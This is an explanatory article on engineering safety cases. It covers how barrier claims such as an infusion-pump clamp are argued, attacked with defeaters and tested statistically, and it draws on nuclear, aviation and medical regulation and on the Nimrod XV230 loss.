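# Safety case arguments for claimed barriers, and how assessors justify rating risk below an automated suggestion

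## Safety cases, barriers and risk ratings

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, usually for a regulator to examine. Much of the argument concerns barriers. A barrier is anything people rely on to stop a hazard from causing harm, or to limit the harm, such as a valve, a piece of software, a checking procedure or a nurse.

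### A pump and its clamp

An infusion pump illustrates how the terms fit together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these pumps, describes them in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) as devices that pump fluids into a patient in a controlled manner. One hazard the FDA lists is uncontrolled flow, or free flow, in which the drug runs into the patient under gravity rather than at the rate the pump sets. This can happen when a valve in the line breaks, the pump is much higher than the point where the drug enters the body, or damage to the line opens a vent.

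Suppose the tubing has a clamp that snaps shut when someone takes the tubing out of the pump. The clamp is a barrier. A barrier claim states how reliably the clamp will close when needed, for example at least 99 times in 100. Each occasion on which the clamp has to act is a demand. A clamp may be used in hundreds of infusions before the first demand, so a long spell without trouble may be poor evidence that it works.

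Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how often to expect it. Risk combines the two, according to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator. In the pump example, with invented numbers, staff pull the tubing out with the drug still hanging above the patient once in 1,000 infusions, and the clamp fails on one in 100 of those occasions, so free flow reaches a patient about once in 100,000 infusions. The risk that remains with the clamp in place is the residual risk. The clamp cuts the likelihood by a factor of 100 but does not change the severity, because free flow is just as dangerous when it does reach a patient. A smaller drug bag would reduce the severity instead, because less of the drug could run in, but free flow would be just as common.

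A risk rating assigns the result a class, such as high, medium or low, or a score, so that an organisation can decide what to do about it. Often a form, formula or default rule first turns a few answers into a suggested rating. If the form has no question about clamps, it will rate the pump as though the clamp were missing, and an assessor (whoever judges the claim or sets the final rating) may reasonably want to lower the rating. But if the clamp jams, or the nurses on one ward have learned to prop it open, the lower rating hides a danger that the suggested rating reflected.

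Showing that a barrier holds does not by itself justify rating a risk below an automated suggestion. The suggested rating may already account for the barrier, in which case an assessor who lowered it because of the barrier would be counting the barrier twice.

### From fixed rules to argued cases

Older safety law tended to specify the barrier. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets, which an inspector could check by counting. The computer scientist John Rushby recounts this history in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), a report on assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security and other properties. Prescriptive law of this kind worked fairly well. The report cites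 figures for British boiler explosions, which killed 636 people in the ten years to 1875 and 185 in the ten years to 1895, even as working pressures rose. Contemporaries credited better design, operation and technology, such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them. But because such rules are based on past accidents, they fit new kinds of system badly.

The British nuclear industry changed first, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to a licensing scheme and a duty to produce a safety case. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of practice in six industries, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) trace that duty to an Act of 1959, revised in 1965, while Rushby gives only the later date. In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens argued more generally that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should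 set goals and leave the methods open.

Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. The new Health and Safety Executive drafted regulations that would have required hazardous sites to write what amounted to a safety case. Before they became law, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community issued a directive that built on the British draft. Offshore oil and gas stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and the government brought them in.

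Rushby records that reportable offshore accidents in Britain then fell by more than 75% within a decade. This is weak evidence for safety cases in particular, because there is no comparison group and an industry that has just lost 167 people is likely to change in many ways at once. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the safety reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. Airliners have an extremely low accident rate, even though regulators certify them without asking for a safety case.

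Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator decides which barriers are enough, and the operator shows that it has them. With a safety case, the operator chooses the barriers and has to justify them with claims, arguments and evidence. For the pump, a prescriptive rule might specify a type of clamp and a test for it. A safety case would start from the claim that free flow is adequately controlled, and the maker could support that with a clamp or with something nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

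This freedom creates extra work, much of it for the regulator, because someone has to judge each argument on its merits. Sujan and colleagues found that many sectors define poorly what makes a safety case acceptable. Rushby worries most that a one-off case may be reviewed only by its developers and the regulator, whereas a widely used standard has been examined by a whole professional community. He would have most developers start from templates that the community has already scrutinised. The British government's *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* records nuclear firms' complaint that it can be hard to tell when there is enough evidence, and that some decisions are too cautious as a result.

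In practice the two approaches overlap. ONR accepts what it calls relevant good practice, meaning controls that usually reduce a risk enough in similar circumstances. A dutyholder (the organisation legally responsible for a system's safety and for its safety case) can follow that practice and skip much of the detailed analysis, or depart from it and argue that the alternative is as good. This works much like following rules when the hazard is familiar, but the dutyholder has to argue from first principles when it is novel.

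### Who must argue what to whom

Only some industries call the result a safety case, and the duties behind the documents differ more than the names do.

British nuclear operators have the most explicit duty. They need a licence to run a nuclear installation, and condition 23 of the standard licence requires them to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews, and ONR would want a robust justification for a gap of more than ten years between them. One example of a barrier claim in *Safety cases*, ONR's current guide for its inspectors, is that the fuel stays intact, and so keeps fission products in, both in normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate. Inspectors judge whether the case is adequate, but it belongs to the licensee, who is also supposed to be its main user.

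A government taskforce under John Fingleton thought that last point was no longer being followed. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended returning safety cases to their original purpose as documents for dutyholders' own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The government backed all 47 of its recommendations in March 2026 (39 Essex Chambers, *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*, 2026). ONR has since replaced two older guides with the single current one (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*). In the new guide, ONR also expects dutyholders to disclose any use of artificial intelligence in drafting a safety case or carrying out its analysis.

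ONR is also revising the broader principles behind the guide. It consulted on a draft until 18 September 2026 and planned to publish the final version in December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), warns that producing a safety case alone does not make an installation safe. The operator also has to do what the case requires, such as keeping to the operating limits and carrying out the maintenance on which the argument depends.

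The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires system safety assessments from any company that wants approval for a new airliner design. The FAA's latest rule on the subject, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), describes the assessment as a structured process for identifying the risks in the design of an aircraft's systems and showing that those systems meet the safety requirements. Its purpose is close to that of a safety case, but the regulator has set far more of the standard in advance. For software, companies usually follow DO-178C, an industry guideline with 71 objectives for the most critical code. Rushby notes that a company that wants to use another method has to justify it, and that DO-178C suggests an assurance case as one way to do so.

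In air traffic control, providers do write safety cases, typically to argue that a change, such as a new service, will be safe. Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, holds that the case should be an adequate means of getting a regulator's approval for the service or project. Sujan and colleagues list the gap between the part of aviation certified mostly by compliance and the part certified by argument among the problems the industry still has to deal with.

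Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, their industry's international standard on risk management, which requires them to keep a risk management file. These records link each hazard to the maker's estimate of the risk, the controls it chose, the checks on those controls and its judgement of the residual risk. The file contains much of the material for a safety case but does not necessarily set out the overall argument.

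The FDA asked for that argument for infusion pumps too. It had seen many reports of software errors, broken components, failed alarms and wrong doses, and traced many of them to faults that better design work could have caught. Its 2014 guidance recommends that makers submit a "safety assurance case" when they seek clearance for a new or modified pump. To get clearance, a maker has to show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The guidance is explicitly non-binding, although Rushby describes it as a requirement. The FDA treats clamps in the tubing as part of the pump system, so a maker can't leave them out of the argument just because another firm supplies them.

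### How safe is safe enough

All of these arguments need a standard to reach. FAA sets one by pairing each class of severity with a class of likelihood.

| Failure condition | What it involves | How rare it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, significantly more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries in the cabin | Remote: not expected on every aeroplane, but possible several times over the lives of a number of aeroplanes of the type |
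| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: possible a few times over the lives of all aeroplanes of the type |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable: not expected in the lives of all aeroplanes of the type, and never the result of a single failure |

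The 2024 rule is also stricter about latent failures, which are failures that nobody detects when they happen. A clamp that has jammed open is one example, because the pump runs normally until someone takes the tubing out. Where two failures would together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the aircraft maker has to show that adding more protection is impractical, that a catastrophe would still be remote once the hidden failure had occurred, and that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

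British health and safety law relies mainly on a more open-ended test, which is that risks must be reduced "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safety measures until the next one would take too much money, time or trouble for the risk it would remove. "Too much" has traditionally meant grossly disproportionate, so a measure is still compulsory when its burden somewhat exceeds its benefit. ONR takes no account of whether the dutyholder can afford it.

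The test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and is now in some doubt. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) recounts that the UK's highest court examined it in 2011, and that a judgment there described gross disproportion as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The government plans to define the phrase in legislation, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith.

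Under ALARP, a dutyholder must do more than prove that its barriers work. By this test, a pump maker with good evidence for its clamp would still have to say what else it could do about free flow, such as adding a second valve, and why it shouldn't do it. British practice defines a region of risk so high that the system may not operate, a region so low that nobody needs to do more, and a wide band between them where the outcome depends on the ALARP argument. ONR examines that argument in more detail where the risk is high, so an assessor who lowers a rating also reduces the scrutiny the system will get afterwards, which makes a mistaken reduction harder to catch.

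## How the argument that a barrier holds is built and attacked

A claim about a barrier depends on several other claims. For example, if the claim is that the pump's clamp will close at least 99 times in 100, the clamp must be able to stop free flow when it closes, and it must close when someone pulls the tubing out. It must not fail at the same time as the other barriers the maker relies on. People must also make, fit and use it in the way the argument assumes. Strength in one of these areas does not make up for a gap in another, so a clamp that closes every time in the laboratory gives no protection on a ward where the nurses have taped it open.

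### The argument for the clamp

Suppose the pump also has an alarm that sounds when someone opens its door, as a reminder to shut the line by hand. The maker might claim that when someone removes the tubing while the drug is hanging above the patient, the clamp stops the flow at least 99 times in 100, even if the alarm has failed. The table uses invented details to break this claim down until each part rests on something a reviewer could inspect.

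| What the claim needs | Narrower claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A closed clamp stops the flow | It holds the drug back with the bag at the greatest height hospitals use | Bench tests at that height with the thinnest approved fluid |
| | After removal, the drug has no route around the clamp | Drawings of the line and an analysis of each route to the patient |
| The clamp closes when needed | It closes after fast, slow and crooked pulls | Trials in which nurses take tubing out of working pumps |
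| | Its spring is strong enough to shut the tubing completely | Force measurements on clamps from the production line |
| It does not fail along with the alarm | No single part operates both | Mechanical and electrical drawings |
| | Faults that silence the alarm leave the clamp working | Tests in which engineers jam the door latch and cut the power |
| People fit and use it as assumed | The factory fits every clamp the right way round | Inspection records |
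| | Hospitals buy only tubing that has the clamp | Purchasing records |
| | Nurses leave the clamp free to close | The user manual and training records |

All nine narrower claims have to hold. If an assessor were 90% sure of each, and their doubts were unrelated, they would be only about 39% sure that all nine hold (0.9 to the power of nine). Doubts usually overlap, so the real figure would probably be higher, but a case can still be weak overall even when every claim in it looks well supported.

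Engineers call this way of setting out a case "claims, arguments and evidence". The table contains only claims and evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, and it is easy to leave out because it often seems obvious.

In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the connecting step a warrant, meaning the reason for thinking that the data support the claim. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) treats his model as the foundation of modern safety arguments. For the clamp, the data might be that it closed in every trial. The warrant is that nurses in the trials pulled the tubing out much as nurses on wards do, and the backing for the warrant might be a study of real wards. Toulmin's model also includes a qualifier, such as "at least 99 times in 100", and exceptions, such as a clamp that someone has taped open. People who agree about the data can still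 disagree about the warrant. If the nurses in the trials knew that engineers were watching and pulled more carefully than usual, the results are still accurate, but they support the claim less well.

ONR's example for its inspectors, the claim that nuclear fuel stays intact in normal operation and anticipated faults, needs the same treatment. The claim covers only those conditions, so a licensee can't take credit for it in accidents worse than the designers anticipated. To support it, the licensee might have to show that the list of faults is complete, that the fuel stays cool enough in each of them, and that the fuel in the reactor matches the fuel in the analysis. The evidence ONR mentions includes calculations, experiments, operating experience and reports validating the computer codes. A calculation might supply the data, and a validation report would back the warrant by showing that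 the code had correctly predicted experimental results.

### Diagrams and the separate argument for confidence

Many safety cases present the argument as a diagram. In the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each claim is a "goal". Arrows lead from it to the narrower goals that support it, and finally to "solutions", which are references to evidence. Other boxes give the strategy for breaking a goal down and the context in which it applies.

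In Hawkins's simplified diagram for an insulin pump, the top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Context boxes define "the pump" by its design document, "routine use" by the user's guide, and "adequately safe" as having reduced all the risks as low as reasonably practicable. Three narrower goals cover low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The context boxes matter as much as the goals, because the argument doesn't cover a pump that the factory builds differently from the design document.

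A diagram makes an argument's structure easier to see but cannot make the argument good, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues point out in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. ONR does not require any notation and tells inspectors not to insist on one.

Hawkins and colleagues propose writing two linked arguments instead of one. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Software tests, for example, can mislead if the testers did not follow the procedure or accidentally tested a different version. In the clamp example, "the clamp closed in every trial" belongs in the safety argument, and "the trials used the clamp that is now on sale" belongs in the confidence argument. When developers mix the two, the result tends to be long and rambling, with material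 added just in case.

The confidence argument attaches to the safety argument wherever the safety argument relies on an inference, context or evidence. At each point, the developers have to give grounds for believing it, identify what they still do not know, and explain why the remaining gaps are small enough to accept. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. These gaps can also help a reviewer decide where to look for evidence against the safety claim. If nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, for example, the reviewer should ask how likely a check would be to find one.

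Separating the arguments has a possible cost, which is that the most doubtful material may end up in the part that fewer people read.

### What the nuclear regulator looks for

ONR's June 2026 guide largely keeps the standards of the guides it replaced. Inspectors should be able to follow a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. The amount of evidence they should find depends on the plant's stage. A safety case for an early design can consist largely of intentions and principles, but one for an operating plant needs fully developed arguments.

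The guide also lists symptoms of weak cases, many of which can undermine a barrier claim. A case may not match the actual plant because the builders departed from the design, equipment has aged, nobody has considered the combined effect of many modifications, or the writers did not talk to the operators. It may include unrealistic reliability figures, or rely on operators to act in time with little evidence that they can. It may depend on outside services, such as power or water, without enough evidence that they will be available. Some writers use probabilities or administrative controls to make up for missing engineering evidence.

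Other symptoms concern the attitude behind the case. ONR warns inspectors about a "good news culture", in which writers play down difficulties or dismiss them with weak arguments. Another symptom is an action plan that lists problems the operator could readily fix but sets no firm dates for fixing them.

The list also includes excessive caution. ONR wants the case to give a balanced view of the risk, so an inspector should object to unexplained pessimism as well as unexplained optimism. This gives some support to an assessor who thinks a suggested rating is too high, provided the assessor can explain why. The list reflects ONR's experience with poor cases, but it includes no figures for how common each symptom is.

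### Nimrod XV230

An appendix to the guide is about XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The fire started in a bay low in the fuselage that the crew could not reach, where fuel met a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, available separately as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the accident to three design decisions: the original hot-air duct of about 1969, an air-conditioning pack added in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment fitted in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and that a leak from a coupling in the fuel pipes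 was the next most likely source.

If the fuel overflowed, nothing on the aircraft had to break. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, points out that the duct was meant to be hot and the valve that released the fuel worked as designed. People who looked only for components that might fail would have missed the danger.

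Regulations required a safety case for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority compares several statements in the safety case with the aircraft itself.

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft |
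|---|---|
| The bay has a system to detect and suppress fire | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it routinely in flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts of the ducting had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had one a fortnight |

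The leak rate should have looked too low. If it applied to a whole aircraft, nearly 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly continuously to produce one leak a fortnight.

The most serious error in the barrier claims was the fire suppression system, which did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority notes that such a claim could also discourage people from thinking further about fire. A blank entry in the safety case would at least have shown that the bay had no protection. The mistake about the insulation probably mattered too. According to a Ministry of Defence statement carried by Wired-Gov (2007), the fuel probably reached the pipe through a gap between two types of insulation.

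The safety case was also unfinished. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was both. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was left. The project team had not read the reports carefully. It later went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate.

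QinetiQ was supposed to catch such problems. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, failed to ask intelligent questions, and signed the work off without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

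Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident. Nimrods had flown for 30 years, so those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and that they only had to document this. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, whose logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that there had been mistakes in the hazard assessment, Army Technology reported.

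BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is a fair point, because most of the wreckage disappeared and the inquiry had to work with probabilities. But uncertainty about the cause does not make the safety case sound, because the bay had no fire suppression regardless of where the fuel came from.

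### Whether safety cases invite people to confirm safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Hawkins summarises her main objection as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion already reached and ignore evidence against it. The format seems to encourage this. Someone who starts with "the pump is safe" and asks at every box what supports it will collect supporting evidence, but the procedure doesn't require them to ask what would show that the pump is dangerous.

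Haddon-Cave makes much the same complaint about GSN. He thinks it can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because the top goal is to prove that the system is safe. He is also wary of large diagrams, having seen some that were yards long.

The problem gets worse when engineers write the safety case after finishing the design, because finding a serious flaw then means an expensive redesign, and everyone has a reason not to find one. Tim Kelly, who developed a standard method for building GSN arguments, calls the result the "apologetic safety case", in which engineers admit that something does not quite work as intended and then explain why this is acceptable. An assessor who wants to lower a rating can easily slip into arguing the same way.

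Nimrod partly supports Leveson's objection. It shows people assuming their conclusion, but their mistakes were crude, and someone who worked on the aircraft could have corrected several of them in an afternoon. The case shows what can happen when nobody checks, but it is weaker evidence of whether careful people go wrong when they use the same format. The objection seems harder to dismiss when applied to careful people, since confirmation bias can affect them too.

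Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases". He also agreed with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that people writing a case should argue that the risks are controlled and state where work remains, instead of arguing that the system is safe. The new name alone probably would not change much. Involving maintainers would have been more useful for the Nimrod, because they knew about the leaks.

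The other reply is to make the method include a search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report of a failure that was supposed to be impossible. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

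Hawkins recommends that developers stop after adding each level of the argument and look for significant defeaters before continuing. They can respond to a defeater by presenting evidence against it, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an argument about how people will operate the system, or arranging to monitor for the problem once the system is in use. In his insulin pump example, the developers learn of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard missing from their list. They add it to the list and give it its own goal. Without that goal, the top claim would have been wrong, however well they had argued the original three goals.

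He would also record the defeaters that turned out to be mistaken, so later readers can see what the developers considered. Independent reviewers then attack the case again. They may know of failures elsewhere and are more likely to notice an assumption the developers never wrote down.

### Three attacks on the clamp

Suppose a reviewer visits some hospitals and finds that on one ward in 20 the nurses tape the clamp open because it gets in the way when they fill the line. This rebuts the claim that nurses leave the clamp free to close. If those wards are otherwise typical, the clamp fails about six times in 100 instead of once (all of the 5% of removals that happen on those wards, plus 1% of the rest). Free flow then reaches a patient about six times in 100,000 infusions. Laboratory testing would not have revealed this. More training is a weak answer, because training records were the evidence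 for the rebutted claim. The maker would do better to redesign the clamp so that it no longer gets in the way, and then send someone back to the wards to check how nurses use it.

The reviewer next asks how old the clamps were when engineers measured their springs. The clamps were new, but hospitals store tubing for up to two years. This undercuts the evidence without showing that any clamp has failed. The maker can respond by repeating the measurements on clamps stored for two years. If the old springs still shut the tubing completely, the defeater is defeated and the claim stands with better support than before. If they let some of the drug through, the maker has found a rebuttal and has to change the spring or shorten the shelf life.

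The last attack works even if all nine narrower claims are true. A crack in the line lets air in while the tubing is still in the pump, and the drug runs into the patient under gravity. The clamp isn't triggered because nobody has removed the tubing. The claim about the clamp is true, but it does not follow that "free flow is adequately controlled".

The size of the problem depends on how often lines crack. Removal would cause free flow 100 times in 100,000 infusions without the clamp and once with it. If cracks cause another ten cases either way, the clamp reduces the total from 110 to 11, a tenfold reduction. The maker needs another barrier for cracked lines, such as a valve that opens only under pump pressure. Until there is one, an assessor who credits the clamp with a hundredfold reduction in all free flow overstates its effect tenfold.

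### How well review works

Nimrod had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Kelly thinks a safety case needs someone who can build the argument and someone who can criticise it, and that the critic is too often missing.

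This testimony comes from experienced people and is probably right about the reviews they saw. But inquiries begin with accidents, so they mostly examine reviews that failed. They cannot show how many bad arguments reviewers catch before anyone is hurt. Hawkins believes ineffective use of safety cases is much more common than good practice, but gives no count. He demonstrates his own method on one simplified pump, with no comparison group, and leaves trials by independent developers to later work. The method may well help people find more flaws, but he has not measured this.

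Sujan and colleagues found no good evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have saved XV230. That judgement concerns only one aircraft, but it is fairly strong because the RAF had already seen frequent leaks, and fuel running back along the fuselage after refuelling.

The effect of searching for defeaters on accidents is difficult to study because catastrophes are rare. It should be easier to test whether the search helps reviewers notice flaws. Researchers could plant known errors in a safety case, including a barrier that does not exist, and randomly assign reviewers either to search for defeaters or to review the case as they normally would. They could then count the errors each group found and the false alarms it raised.

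In the meantime, an assessor has to judge a review by what the reviewers did. QinetiQ's signature was of very little use because nobody there had read the reports. A note that two reviewers had checked 40 pumps on four wards and found three clamps taped open would be much more useful, even though it would count against the claim.

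## How a barrier is tested and how much reliability may be claimed

If a pump's clamp closes at least 99 times in 100, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.01. The most direct way to support this claim is to create demands deliberately and count the failures. The number of tests needed rises quickly as the claimed pfd falls, and the smallest pfds would need more tests than anyone could finish. British nuclear inspectors therefore limit the reliability a dutyholder may claim for software and want other evidence alongside the tests.

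### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a barrier fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants confidence C that the pfd is no higher than p needs enough tests that a barrier exactly that bad would have a chance of at most 1 − C of passing them all:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

The next step is to take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

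n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a pfd of 0.001 and 99% confidence, the right-hand side is 4.60517 / 0.0010005, or about 4,602.9, so the tester needs 4,603 tests without a failure.

Tests on the protection computer at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, took about five minutes each on average, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). The last column of the table shows how long the tests would take at that pace on one test rig running day and night.

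| Claimed pfd | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Time for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 4 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 38 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

A confidence of 99% means that a barrier with a pfd above the limit would have had at most a 1% chance of passing all the tests. It does not mean that the claim has a 99% chance of being true.

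The 95% column follows the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the tester can claim a pfd of about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule of three also helps judge a good record in service. Suppose hospitals have used a clamp in 100,000 infusions and no drug has run in freely. At one demand in 1,000 infusions, as in the earlier example, the clamp has faced only about 100 demands. By the rule, that record supports a pfd of 0.03, which is three times the maker's figure.

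One failure weakens the claim but does not necessarily invalidate it. The tester must then include the chance that a bad barrier fails exactly once, so the condition becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C. With one failure in 4,603 tests, confidence in a pfd of 0.001 falls from 99% to about 94%. To claim 99%, the tester would need about 6,600 tests with no more than one failure. The tester should decide before testing how many failures to allow, because continuing until the results are good enough gives a bad barrier extra chances to pass.

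### What the count assumes

The formula works only if the tests are a fair sample of real demands. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) list the conditions under which engineers can use it to calculate a product's reliability from its operating hours.

The tests must be independent. A program that keeps data from one test in memory may behave differently in the next, so testers have to return it to the same starting state before each test. With a physical barrier, pulling the tubing out of one pump 459 times would mostly show that one clamp works, so the maker should test many clamps from different production batches.

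The tests must also have a realistic demand profile, meaning the mix of situations in which demands arise and how often each occurs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile in the tests be identical to the one in service, because even a small difference can greatly change the pfd. Suppose a barrier fails once in 1,000 demands of the kinds tested, and always fails on a kind that the tests left out. If that kind makes up just 1% of real demands, the pfd is about 0.011, which is 11 times the figure from the tests. Their example is a program that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating records don't include that combination, because nobody thought maintenance was relevant, and the program fails whenever the combination occurs in its new use.

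Sometimes the missing condition is one the developers believe cannot matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Tests with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence, however many were run.

The tests must also detect every failure. Engineers can't check thousands of results by eye, so they build an automatic checker, called an oracle. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, tested a replacement controller for a pressure relief valve by comparing its behaviour with that of a model controller and the obsolete controller it was replacing. If an oracle misses half of all failures, 4,603 apparent passes support a probability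 of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.002 instead of 0.001.

Finally, the system has to stay the same during and after the tests. EDF Energy tested a device that should raise an alarm when strain in a component changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. Engineers ran more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each, with random changes in strain. Roughly a tenth of the tests also included a fault, such as a broken wire. The device missed some changes just beyond the alarm threshold because an undocumented feature rounded the time setting down to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the settings and ran a fresh set of tests, with no failures.

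If those tests were realistic, they support a pfd of about 0.0015 at 99% confidence. The engineers used simplified patterns of strain chosen with expert advice, so the figure depends on how sound that advice was.

It was fair to restart the tests because the engineers had changed the device. Repeating them on an unchanged device would be misleading. A barrier with a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests in a row, but if its maker could run the whole series ten times, it would have nearly a 10% chance of passing at least once.

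Testing of this kind is also expensive, even for modest claims. EDF Energy spent about £50,000 to £70,000 on tests of some motor protection relays, including non-statistical tests, to show with high confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 0.01. The work took about two years, though Kuball attributes part of that to Covid restrictions.

### Starting from a prior belief

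The formula ignores everything the assessor knew before the first test. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor starts with a probability for each possible pfd and updates these probabilities as results come in. If every pfd from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough for a 99% probability that the pfd is at most 0.001, compared with 4,603 under the formula.

The method makes more difference when the assessor has other evidence, such as a good inspection of the design. In a simplified example, three assessors agree that a barrier's pfd is either 0.0001 or 0.001, and each wants to be 99% sure that it is 0.0001. The first starts out 90% sure of this and needs 2,663 failure-free tests. The second thinks the two values equally likely and needs 5,103. The third is 90% sure that the pfd is 0.001 and needs 7,543. This is a reasonable way to use other evidence, but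 the first assessor saves time only if there was a good reason to be 90% sure. The safety case should give that reason as well as the test results.

Bayesian analysis does not solve the problem of showing by testing that a failure rate is extremely low. Ladkin and Littlewood regard two papers from 1993 as the standard works on this problem. In one of them, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 99% confidence, a tester would need about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 525,000 years on one machine or 525 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also examined ways to reduce the testing, and concluded that extrapolating from the faults that engineers have found and fixed still takes far too long. Running several versions of a program helps only if the versions fail independently, and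 showing this to the necessary degree would take as much testing as before.

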